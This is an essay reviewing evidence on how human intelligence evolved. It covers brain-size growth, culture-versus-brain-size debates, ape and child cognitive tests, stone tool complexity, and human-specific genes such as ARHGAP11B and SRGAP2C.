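Brain volume in the human line roughly tripled over the last 3 million years. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives about 450 cubic centimeters for *Australopithecus*, an early hominin with a brain about the size of an ape's, and 1,350 to 1,500 for *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals. The earliest hominins had brains of about 350 cubic centimeters.

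Biologists disagree about whether this growth was gradual or came in bursts when new species arose. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 285 fossil skulls, separating change within species from differences between them. Later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier ones, after allowing for body mass. This is evidence against growth mainly in bursts, which would have left little change within a species. The trend was steeper in more recent species, and steepest in Neanderthals. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also finds that the growth of hominin brains relative to body size accelerated.

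Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no matching estimate of body mass, so Püschel and colleagues drew plausible values at random from related fossils. They repeated the analysis with 1,000 versions of the data, varying the body masses, uncertain dates and disputed species labels, and the results held up. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* instead describes long periods without growth in brain size, in single regions and sometimes across Africa, Asia and Europe, and concludes that the increase was not smooth. Both descriptions could be partly right, because an upward trend within a species doesn't rule out long pauses.

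Either way, the average pace was slow. Brain volume grew from 450 to 1,400 cubic centimeters over 120,000 generations, or about 0.001% per generation. That is a fifth of the rate in Nilsson and Pelger's deliberately pessimistic model of eye evolution. At the model's rate, brain volume would have tripled in under 600,000 years. Selection could probably have enlarged the brain much faster than it did, so the 3 million years it took do not measure how hard larger brains were to design.

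Two hominin species with small brains complicate the idea that larger brains explain the human difference. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago. It stood about a meter tall and had a brain of around 430 cubic centimeters, about the size of a chimpanzee's, but it seems to have made fairly sophisticated stone tools. It may also have crossed the sea by boat, although its ancestors could have drifted there on floating debris. *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimeters and lived at the same time as Neanderthals. Its discoverers argue that it buried its dead deep in a cave, but many archaeologists find the evidence unconvincing.

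If *Homo floresiensis* made the tools, a hominin with a chimpanzee-sized brain could do things that no chimpanzee does in the wild. Brain size would then be only part of the explanation, and the rest would be how the brain was organized or what the hominin learned from others. The tools are better evidence for this than the disputed burials. But *Homo floresiensis* may have descended from a larger-brained species and kept some of that species' abilities as its brain shrank, so it doesn't show that a hominin could have developed those abilities with a small brain from the beginning. The two species also don't overturn the general trend, since Püschel and colleagues got the same results when they treated them separately.

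### Why brains usually stay small

Neurons need a lot of energy. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* compared rodents and primates and found that a brain's energy use rises roughly in line with its number of neurons. The human brain accounts for about 20 of the 100 watts a person uses at rest. At the same rate per neuron, a brain with 30 billion neurons would use about 7 watts. The other 13 watts come to about 270 kilocalories a day, which an ancestor would have had to find even during a drought.

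*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that other great apes lack the energy to support more neurons, and that human ancestors escaped this limit. They may have done so by cooking, which makes more of the energy in food available.

Large brains also make labor long and dangerous, because a human baby's head barely fits through its mother's pelvis. Much of the brain's growth therefore happens after birth, so parents have to feed and protect a helpless child for years. All of these disadvantages make natural selection less likely to favor a larger brain, even if it works better.

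A brain can stay small even if it is easy to enlarge, because the extra neurons may use more energy than they help the animal obtain. On the figures above, an extra billion neurons would use about 0.2% of a person's energy. If they helped the person find only 0.1% more food, and did nothing else for survival or reproduction, selection would remove them, however simple the genetic change was and however much it increased intelligence. Gorillas may have had mutations for larger brains many times and lost them each time for this reason. The guppy experiment fits this explanation, since guppies soon evolved larger brains when researchers bred them for brain size.

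So the fact that most animals have kept small brains is weak evidence of how hard it is to scale up a brain. But in hominins, the benefits of extra neurons must have outweighed the drawbacks, perhaps because there was more and more to learn from other people.

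## Whether culture explains the human difference

A larger brain is more useful to an animal that has a lot to learn, and people have more to learn than any other animal. They learn from one another so well that knowledge builds up over generations, beyond what any individual could invent. Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Michael Tomasello, who study the evolution of culture, argue that this cumulative culture is the main difference between people and other apes. Henrich makes the strongest claim, arguing in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people without this inherited knowledge would not be much more intelligent than apes.

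If he is right, natural selection only had to produce a brain that could learn well from others, and people did the rest of the search that led to farming and mathematics.

### A loop between brains and knowledge

Suppose a group of early hominins knows a few useful things, such as how to get marrow out of bones. Children who learn these things quickly eat better and leave more offspring, so selection favors larger brains and a stronger tendency to watch and copy. Better learners pass on more of what they were taught and sometimes improve it. The group then knows more, which makes learning even more valuable, and the cycle repeats. Some of the knowledge, such as how to cook, also helps people get the energy that larger brains need.

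This loop is hard to start. A large brain uses too much energy if there is little to learn, and there is little to learn until animals have large brains. Henrich suggests that hominins got past this obstacle when they came down from the trees. On the ground, their hands were free and they could find tools that others had dropped. Predators forced them into larger groups, where there were more individuals to copy. Lasting bonds between parents gave each child more known relatives, who could help feed it while its brain slowly grew. Henrich calls this account speculative. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (2023) describes models with several barriers to accumulating knowledge, which could explain why only humans have so much of it.

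The startup problem could have held back other clever animals for tens of millions of years. But like the other drawbacks of large brains, it is not evidence that a better brain is hard to design.

Tomasello puts more weight on psychology. People can form a goal together, teach each other, and attend to the same thing while knowing that they are both attending to it. His research group proposed the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that these social skills appear early in childhood and let children learn everything else.

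### Apes and two-year-olds on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested the cultural hypothesis against the idea that people have greater general intelligence. If general intelligence explains the difference, children should outperform apes by about as much on physical problems as on social ones. If the cultural hypothesis is right, there should be an age at which children are no better than apes at physical problems but already far better at social ones.

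The subjects were 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans from a care center in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. In the physical tasks they had to follow hidden food as cups moved, choose the larger of two amounts, or pick the tool that would work. In the social tasks they had to copy a solution, understand or produce gestures, follow someone's gaze, or work out what a person was trying to do. The table shows the average share of correct responses.

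| Scale | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All physical tasks** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| **All social tasks** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |

The averages fit the cultural hypothesis almost perfectly, but the individual tasks fit it less well. About two-thirds of the social gap between children and chimpanzees comes from social learning, a single task with three trials. The tie on causality depends on a task with only one trial, in which the subject had to reach food with a stick. 74% of chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of children. On the other three causality tasks, children averaged 80% and chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and her colleagues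 acknowledge that the special human ability may therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

Guessing also made the physical scores more alike. Subjects could be right by chance a third or half of the time in most of the physical tasks, but not in most of the social tasks.

### Were the tests fair to apes?

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, list this experiment among nine they consider unsound. In all nine, researchers tested apes in cages and children outside them. The children's families pointed at things and handed them objects every day, whereas most of the apes had grown up in institutions. The groups also differed in age. Herrmann's chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old.

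Leavens and colleagues give two examples of how much such differences can matter. In an earlier experiment by Tomasello's group, eight apes as a group did worse than children at using a person's pointing to find a hidden object, but the two apes that had been raised among people did about as well as the children. In another study, researchers placed toys less than 2 meters from infants and food 6 meters from apes, all out of reach. About half of the infants pointed from where they were, while every ape first went as close as it could. When Leavens and others placed food about as far from 166 chimpanzees as the toys had been from the infants, about half of the chimpanzees also signaled from where they were.

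Rearing can have lasting effects on other abilities too. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (2020) describes chimpanzees that had spent their first two years in poor conditions. As adults, they adapted to changed rules less well than chimpanzees raised by their mothers, although all had lived in the same place for the previous six years.

Herrmann and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. Their apes lived in unusually rich surroundings, in close contact with human caretakers. The apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects, and boldness had no relation to social scores. Earlier studies with the same social tasks had found no sign that apes did better with a tester of their own species. But Herrmann and colleagues also mention that dogs, which were bred to live with people, do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones.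 This suggests that the social tasks partly measure how used a species is to dealing with people.

The rearing objection is serious because it explains the pattern of results as well as the cultural hypothesis does. An ape doesn't need experience with people to remember where food is, but it may need a lot of it to understand pointing. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the children's advantage was innate.

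It is also a weak test of the scaling view, because a two-and-a-half-year-old's brain is still developing. Slightly older children learned to choose the odd one out in about a tenth of the trials that chimpanzees needed, as described in the previous section.

Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 13 macaques and 5 baboons. Apart from the stick task, which no monkey solved, the monkeys did about as well as the apes on most scales, and the macaques did better than both ape species at understanding others' minds. A baboon has fewer than half as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee, so these results count against the idea that ability rises steadily with brain size. They also suggest that the tests may be poor measures of ability. Schmitt and colleagues doubt that macaques understand minds better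 than chimpanzees do, because an animal can follow someone's gaze by reflex. The physical tasks may have been too easy, and the social ones too specific to humans, to show real differences between monkeys and apes.

### What chimpanzees and bumblebees can copy

Chimpanzees scored only 10% on social learning, but the task gave them three chances to copy a human. Two studies published in March 2024 gave animals much more time and used demonstrators of their own species. Both addressed the claim that only people can learn things from others that they could not have invented alone. In a strict version of this claim, each ape reinvents its group's techniques and learns from others, at most, where to look and which objects matter.

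van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, placed a kind of vending machine in the enclosures of two groups of chimpanzees in Zambia, 66 animals in all. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it against a spring, put the ball in a hole in the drawer, and push the drawer back. About 75 balls lay nearby. In three months nobody worked the drawer successfully, although many tried and both groups once broke the lid off. The researchers then trained one female from each group over eight days and let the others watch her. In 39 two-hour sessions, 14 more chimpanzees learned the trick, each after seeing it at least nine times. Those who had watched more successes tended to learn sooner.

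Besides adding a demonstrator, the researchers moved the machine to the fence of the indoor building and had a person hand out the peanuts. But the link between watching and learning is hard to explain if the chimpanzees learned nothing from each other. The researchers can't say whether the chimpanzees copied the whole technique or only learned which parts to handle.

In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024), bees had to push aside a blue tab on a box, for no reward, before they could push a red tab and reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. Training demonstrators took about two days and required a temporary reward under the blue tab. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned both steps by foraging with a demonstrator, without any reward for the first.

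All five bees that learned to open the box had followed demonstrators that squeezed between the tabs in a single movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately learned to open it. A bee that stays close behind a squeezing demonstrator makes nearly the same movement itself, so it may not need to understand or imitate anything. Bridges and colleagues can't rule out that one bee in a million would open the box alone, but foraging bees live only days or weeks.

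Culture didn't accumulate in either experiment. People designed and taught the skill, and the animals passed it on without improving it. The results do show that learning something too hard to invent doesn't require a human brain, or even a large one. Other animals may improve what they pass on. In an experiment described by Bridges and colleagues, pairs of homing pigeons found shorter routes when researchers kept replacing one bird with a newcomer, although a single pigeon could in theory have found the same route.

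### Cultures that stop

In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) accept that animal cultures can accumulate changes and pass them on accurately. A young leafcutter ant queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new colony, and after millions of years of this the fungus differs genetically from its wild relatives. Humpback whale songs grow more complex and spread between groups. Morgan and Feldman think human culture is different because it can keep accumulating changes, whereas animal cultures change for a while and then reach a limit.

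Morgan explained the proposed cause in ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) with the example of making his sons' breakfast. He has to get out the pots, add the right amounts in the right order, stir until the food thickens, and serve it. Each of these subgoals has its own steps. An animal that can't keep such nested sequences in mind can't learn a technique that requires them, however good its teacher is.

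Under this proposal, part of the explanation lies in the individual brain rather than the group. The ability to hold longer nested sequences closely resembles the larger information capacity that Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest, and more neurons might provide it. So open-endedness is not clearly evidence for culture over brain size.

It is also hard to verify that an animal culture has stopped developing, because biologists have watched animal cultures for decades at most, and very slow change over that time looks the same as none. An observer who visited our ancestors at almost any time in the first 2 million years of stone tools might well have judged that their culture had reached its limit. Claims that human culture has grown more complex need care too. *Complexity and technological evolution* (2017) points out that some of the usual evidence only counts scientific contributions, and a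 larger number of inventions doesn't mean that each one is more complex.

### When knowledge began to accumulate

Stone tools can help date the start of cumulative culture. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, counted the steps needed to make tools from different periods. For comparison, they also counted the steps for tools made by living primates, tools made by inexperienced people, and stones flaked at random, which took between one and six.

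According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago toolmaking took 1 to 6 steps, the same range as for the comparison tools. It took 4 to 7 steps over the next 1.2 million years and 5 to 18 after about 600,000 years ago. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by then at the latest. Regular fire use and stone blades fixed to handles date from the same broad period. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives a similar range of 750,000 to 125,000 years ago and adds that people today find it very hard to learn to make such handled tools just by watching.

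Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, measure complexity by how deeply steps are nested rather than by how many there are. Striking a flake in the oldest style involves four levels, and a later style, in which the maker first prepares the surface to be struck, involves six. Morgan considers this kind of nesting decisive.

The date of 600,000 years ago could easily be too late. Beginners today have brains three times the size of an early hominin's and a lifetime of experience with manufactured objects, so a technique they can work out alone may have been far beyond an early hominin without help. Knowledge about plants, tracking or wood also leaves almost no trace.

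On the other hand, early toolmakers may have copied less than archaeologists tend to assume. Tennie and colleagues, in *Resetting the null hypothesis*, compare early stone tools to beehives, which look designed although bees don't learn from each other how to build them. *The acheulean handaxe* (2016) raises a similar possibility for handaxes, the teardrop-shaped tools that hominins made until 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. If toolmakers learned to make both handaxes and later tools entirely from each other, it is hard to explain why tools changed so much faster after handaxes.

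Experiments with apes haven't settled the matter. Orangutans can make simple sharp stones spontaneously, but in *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make* (2023), four chimpanzees did not learn to do so from any of six kinds of demonstration. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that hominins ever lost the skill. We would expect an unbroken record if each generation taught the next, but also if each generation could easily reinvent the tools.

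### Does group size drive technology?

If knowledge is what matters, people with equally good brains should have different technology depending on how many others they can learn from. Henrich made this argument in a 2004 paper about Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 people there had one of the simplest sets of tools ever recorded. Their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish but at some point stopped doing both.

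In Henrich's model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than their model, typically by an amount α. The results vary, and β measures how widely, so a few learners do better than the person they copied. The average change in skill per generation is

β(ln N + 0.577) − α.

A larger group is more likely to contain someone who got lucky, and everyone in the next generation copies that person. For a skill with α seven times β, about 600 learners are enough to prevent decline, but if α is nine times β, it takes about 4,500. A population cut off from its neighbors can therefore lose its most difficult techniques without becoming less intelligent.

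Laboratory experiments support parts of this. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (2024) reviews studies in which chains of volunteers made paper airplanes, baskets or stone handaxes, each learning from earlier members. The products were more likely to improve when people could teach or talk, and when groups were larger or only partly connected. Some improved even though nobody understood why they worked, because people copied whatever did best. But the volunteers already had language and a lifetime of culture, so these experiments can't show how hominins without either would have done.

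In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues disputed the wider claim, arguing that the models work only under implausible conditions and that their predictions conflict with evidence from archaeology and from living societies. One such condition is that everyone copies the most skilled person in the population, whereas in many small societies children learn mainly from their parents. If children copy only their parents, the average change in Henrich's formula becomes 0.577β − α, which doesn't depend on N.

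The data are mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding societies, those with larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. Earlier tests had given conflicting results. Such correlations also don't show which caused which, since better tools can feed more people. Mark Collard also co-wrote the 2016 critique.

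The number of people in a population may be the wrong measure of its effect on culture. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) shows that when many people learn from one teacher, or copy whatever is common, the variety of their culture changes as it would in a much smaller group. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017) models separate populations in which migrants bring ideas that people can combine with local ones. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) attribute human culture to how hunter-gatherers live, in small camps whose members often move and cooperate with non-relatives.

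Isolation could plausibly cause a group to lose some of its technology, but the Tasmanian case doesn't establish this. Tasmania is one island, and its people may have given up fishing because other food was easier to get. Even in Henrich's model, population size has a weak effect, because skill depends on the logarithm of N. Ten times as many learners raise the manageable α/β by only 2.3.

### Culture against brain size

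Technology improved little while human brains were growing and much more after they stopped, nearly the opposite of what we would expect if ability depended on brain size alone. At the average rate of growth, brain volume would have reached about 1,100 cubic centimeters by 600,000 years ago, completing about 70% of its total increase, but toolmaking had advanced only a few steps. Farming and science came long after brains had reached their present size. *The acheulean handaxe* notes that signs of modern behavior appear at several African sites by 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, disappear between about 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and later return. A genetic improvement to the brain is very unlikely to come and go like this, though knowledge could.

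The early record is a problem for the cultural explanation too. If accumulating knowledge drove brain growth, it did so for over 2 million years while leaving little sign in stone tools. Perhaps the loop didn't need cumulative culture at first. As van Leeuwen and colleagues note, learning from others is worthwhile even for skills an animal could invent, because the animal benefits sooner. But then something else has to explain why chimpanzees, which also learn from each other, didn't evolve larger brains.

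Another test is how people fare without the relevant culture. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* recounts a favorite example of the cultural school, Robert Burke's 1860 expedition across Australia. Burke's party had good equipment and months to learn about the desert, but he and most of his companions died in a region where Aboriginal people lived and found food. This is good evidence that intelligence can't replace local knowledge. It doesn't show that a person without any culture would do no better than an ape, since a chimpanzee wouldn't have survived there either. Testing that would require raising children without any culture, which would be unethical, and cases of severe neglect can't stand in for such a test because neglect also harms development.

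Animals with large brains and little culture could count against brain size as an explanation, but the evidence is poor. An elephant has fewer cortical neurons than a chimpanzee, and researchers still disagree about how many whales have. Whales also have culture, such as their changing songs, but they can't accumulate tools without hands. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and may have inherited cumulative culture from the ancestor we share with them, so neither brain size nor culture clearly separates us from them.

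If larger brains and greater knowledge each caused the other, we can't divide the credit between them, any more than we can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. But we can look at cases where one changed and the other didn't. Over the last 300,000 years, knowledge grew enormously while brain size stayed about the same, so culture explains nearly all of the difference between the first *Homo sapiens* and a modern scientist. Apes raised by people have access to human culture but still have an ape's brain. They learn more than other apes, like the bonobo that understood spoken requests, but none has learned nearly as much as a child does. So culture alone can't explain the difference between an ape and the first people.

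A scientist is a product of both genetic evolution and accumulated culture, so genetic evolution achieved less in the last six million years than a comparison between a scientist and a chimpanzee suggests. The thinking that produced the culture took only about a millionth of the computation in Cotra's evolution anchor. But before culture could accumulate, our ancestors' brains had to change enough to take in what others knew. The change could have been a stronger tendency to copy, an ability to keep track of nested steps, or just more neurons. Neither the tools nor the experiments show how much new genetic design it required.

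## Small genetic and circuit changes with large effects

Comparing genomes is a more direct way to find out how much new design separates humans from apes. If a few small changes made most of the difference, the last stage of human evolution may have been a jump in capability.

Scientific American's *Animal Intelligence and the Evolution of the Human Mind* presented a popular version of this idea in 2008, attributing human intelligence to "subtle refinements in brain architecture". This was based partly on an estimate that humans have only about half a billion more cortical neurons than whales and elephants. By later counts, humans have nearly three times as many as elephants, so there may be less for such refinements to explain than there seemed to be in 2008.

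### Millions of differences, few of them understood

*Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium, 2005) reports about 35 million single-letter differences between humans and chimpanzees, or 1.2% of the DNA that the researchers could line up. This figure excludes DNA found in only one of the species and repetitive regions that nobody could read at the time.

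*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* filled in nearly all of those regions for six other ape species. Between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome had no simple one-to-one match in another. This range covers all the apes, so it isn't the difference between people and chimpanzees, and part of the mismatch comes from the difficulty of aligning repeats. On average, 327 million letters per lineage, or about 10% of the genome, were in regions with a different structure. Many of these regions are repetitive DNA without genes, but others contain genes. Slightly more than 1,000 genes seem to be extra or missing in other apes compared with people.

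Most of the 35 million differences probably have no effect. A mutation that does nothing can still spread to a whole species by luck. If a population has N copies of the genome and each gains about 35 new mutations per generation, there are 35N new mutations, each with a 1 in N chance of eventually spreading to all N copies. About 35 therefore spread by luck in every generation, or 9 million over the 260,000 generations since the split. A similar number spread in the chimpanzee line, and many other differences date back to variation among our common ancestors. So chance can explain most of the 35 million, and the sequences alone don't show which of the rest affected the brain.

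Measuring the effect of a genetic change takes experiments on one change at a time, and nobody can ethically put human genes into a chimpanzee. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* notes that the function of many genes duplicated only in humans is still unknown. *The effect of human-specific genetic variants on neuronal spinogenesis* lists six genes that affect the connections between neurons but whose human variants nobody has characterized. New genes may not be the most important changes. *Developmental gene expression patterns driving species-specific cortical features* describes them as relatively rare and focuses instead on when genes that all mammals share become active.

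### Genes that change the number of cells

Cortical neurons come from progenitor cells, which can either divide into more progenitors or turn into neurons. If the progenitors multiply for longer, the cortex ends up with more neurons. Several of the best-studied human genes affect whether progenitors multiply or turn into neurons.

The gene ARHGAP11B arose about 5 million years ago, when a copying error duplicated part of an older gene. A later mutation replaced a single C in its DNA with a G. *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis* explains that this changed how cells edit the gene's message, which gave the protein a new ending. According to *The Gliocentric Brain*, the gene had no effect on the growth of the cortex before this mutation. Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct group of hominins, also had the gene.

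Researchers have added ARHGAP11B to several animals. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* reports that the gene increased the number of basal progenitors in mouse embryos. Biologists associate these cells with a large cortex. In half of the cases the cortex developed folds, which mice normally lack. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* (Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues, 2018) found that ferrets with the gene produced neurons for longer and had more of them in the upper layers of the cortex. Marmoset fetuses with the gene grew a larger, more folded cortex.

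The closest thing to an experiment on a chimpanzee uses organoids, pieces of brain tissue a few millimeters across grown from stem cells. Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues (2022), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, added the gene to chimpanzee organoids, and within two days the share of basal progenitors among the treated cells had doubled. When they blocked the protein in human organoids, the number of dividing basal progenitors fell to the chimpanzee level. This is good evidence that the gene affects the number of basal progenitors. But organoids don't grow into working brains, and a difference over a few days doesn't show how many neurons an adult would have.

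NOTCH2NL is a small family of genes copied from part of another gene, NOTCH2. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* reports that adding NOTCH2NL to mouse embryos or human organoids kept progenitors multiplying for longer, while removing it made them turn into neurons sooner. People who lack this part of the genome tend to have small heads, and people with an extra copy tend to have large ones, though that part contains other genes too.

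The history of NOTCH2NL involves more than a single lucky duplication. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (Real, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026) reports 26 similar copies of the gene in other apes, several of whose lineages duplicated it independently. Only humans seem to make a stable protein from it, most likely because the human copies have lost four DNA letters near the end of the gene. The working human copies began to diverge between 2.2 and 3.7 million years ago, and they vary a great deal among living people. Only 46 of the 69 human genome copies examined had the version NOTCH2NLB, and in the others another version had usually overwritten it. One version may therefore be able to substitute for another.

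### The dispute over TKTL1

Pinson, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans than Neanderthals*, studied a protein that differs by one amino acid between the two groups. In mice, ferrets and human organoids, the modern human version led to more progenitor cells and more neurons than the Neanderthal version. This suggested that Neanderthals had fewer neurons at the front of the brain, even though their brains were as large as ours.

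However, a few living people carry the Neanderthal version. *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* (Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues, 2025) identified 62 carriers among roughly 450,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Five unrelated carriers had brain scans, and the area and thickness of their frontal lobes mostly fell within the middle half of the range for 2,145 people without the variant. TKTL1 is on the X chromosome, so men with the Neanderthal version have no other copy to compensate. The researchers compared the education of nine such men with that of similar participants, and four of the nine had degrees.

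Five scans can't rule out a modest effect, and people with serious difficulties are less likely to volunteer for such a study. But the laboratory results suggested a large effect, which is hard to reconcile with the findings in these carriers. Perhaps other human genes now compensate for the old version, in which case the change could have mattered more when it first appeared. Either way, a large effect on cells in a dish or an embryo doesn't guarantee a noticeable one in an adult.

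The same study gives reason for caution about lists of "uniquely human" mutations. Molz and colleagues checked 37 protein changes that researchers had thought every living person shared and, for 17 of them, found people who still carry the older version.

### Genes that change wiring and control

SRGAP2C appeared roughly 2.4 million years ago as a partial copy of a gene that controls how connections between neurons mature. The copy's protein blocks the original gene's protein, so connections mature more slowly and become more numerous. In *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function*, Schmidt, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used a modified rabies virus to trace connections in mice. The virus travels backwards from a neuron to the cells that send it signals. In mice with SRGAP2C, neurons in the upper layers of the cortex received more input from other cortical neurons,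 near and far, but no more from deeper parts of the brain. These upper-layer neurons also responded more reliably to touches on the mouse's whiskers.

FOXP2 was once the most famous candidate for a language gene. People with a damaged copy have severe trouble speaking, and the human protein differs from the chimpanzee's in two places. Early analyses suggested that these changes had spread within the last 200,000 years, about when some researchers thought language began. But *From fossils to mind* notes that Neanderthals and Denisovans had the same changes. Later work on a more diverse sample of people found no sign of recent selection. Mice with the human version call somewhat differently, although one experiment found hardly any effect.

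The speech disorder was never good evidence that FOXP2 made the difference between people and apes, because speech can depend on a gene that isn't responsible for that difference.

A newer candidate, NOVA1, does differ between living people and Neanderthals. It affects how neurons edit the RNA from many other genes. The human protein differs by one amino acid, and Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, found the human version in all but six of 650,058 human sequences. They estimated that it gave its carriers an advantage of only about 0.08%. In mice, the human version changed RNA editing in 720 places without changing how strongly the protein binds to RNA. Pups with the human version made fewer calls with jumps in pitch, and adult males made more varied high-pitched calls during courtship. Mother mice showed no preference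 for either kind of pup call, so it isn't clear that the difference matters to mice.

Many other differences lie outside genes, in the sequences that switch genes on and off. Human accelerated regions are stretches of DNA that barely changed in other animals for many millions of years and then changed quickly in the human line. Tan, Higgins and colleagues (2025) studied one of these, HAR123, in *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*. It is 442 letters long and helps form neural progenitors. All mammals have it, and the human and chimpanzee versions differ only subtly in their effects on developing neurons.

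Subtle differences seem to be common among such switches. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* tested eight fast-changing human regions in developing mouse brains and found that several could activate genes. But a switch that activates genes doesn't necessarily work better than an ape's. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* compared two human switches with the chimpanzee versions in organoids and found that the chimpanzee versions were only slightly weaker, a difference that was not statistically significant.

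### Few experiments measure ability

Most of these experiments count cells or connections. The table lists those that also tested what an animal or person could do.

| Change | Subjects | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARHGAP11B added | Mice | Cognitive tests | Better than ordinary mice |
| SRGAP2C added | Mice | Telling two rough textures apart | About 90% learned, compared with 60% |
| SRGAP2C added | Macaques | Taking food out of small holes | Slower at age 3–4, faster at 7–8 |
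| Human NOVA1 | Mice | Spatial memory in a maze | No difference |
| HAR123 removed | Mice | Cognitive flexibility | Worse |
| Neanderthal TKTL1 | People | Educational qualifications | No large difference |

The texture task is the most informative of these. Mice had to feel a surface with their whiskers and lick left or right depending on how far apart its grooves were. Many ordinary mice failed to learn this in the 50 days they were given. Mice with SRGAP2C were more likely to succeed in both of the groups that Schmidt and colleagues tested, but with only 38 mice, the difference barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.043). Mice with the gene also learned faster in an easier stage of training, in which the correct side alternated, so the gene may help with more than feeling textures.

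Meng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, put the same gene into macaques. The monkeys' brains were smaller than normal at three months and still growing at three years, after ordinary macaques' brains had stopped, which is a little like human childhood. As adults, the monkeys were quicker with their fingers and less likely to reach straight for food behind a transparent barrier. The barrier test resembles the cylinder task, which great tits pass about as well as apes, so it is weak evidence of anything humanlike. The brain scans compared only four modified monkeys with four ordinary ones, and the modified monkeys had four to six copies of the gene at random places in the genome.

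The HAR123 result has a different limitation. Removing a switch shows that an animal needs it, as with FOXP2, but not that the human version works better than the chimpanzee one. A fairer test would swap the two versions and measure ability.

These experiments show that a small genetic change can alter the number of neurons or how they connect, and that this sometimes helps a mouse learn. None of them enabled an animal to do something its species can't normally do. That is roughly what we should expect if many changes contributed to human intelligence, but it would also happen if one change was decisive but works only in an ape's brain.

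### One mutation for combining symbols

Some researchers start instead with a proposed difference in how people think. In *Why Only Us* (2016), Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky argue that the core of human language is one operation, which they call Merge. It combines two items into a set, which can then be an item in another merge. Merging "the" with "book" and then adding "read" gives {read, {the, book}}, and this can continue without limit. They think that a small rewiring of the brain, perhaps from a single mutation, produced Merge. In their account, the first person to have it could think better even with nobody to talk to, so it could spread before anyone used it to communicate.

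Their main argument for a single step is that half of Merge is impossible, because an operation either applies to its own results or doesn't. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, call this a fallacy. An operation that is simple to define may require the brain to have several separate abilities, such as storing a group as a unit and retrieving it later. Each could be useful without the others and could have evolved at a different time.

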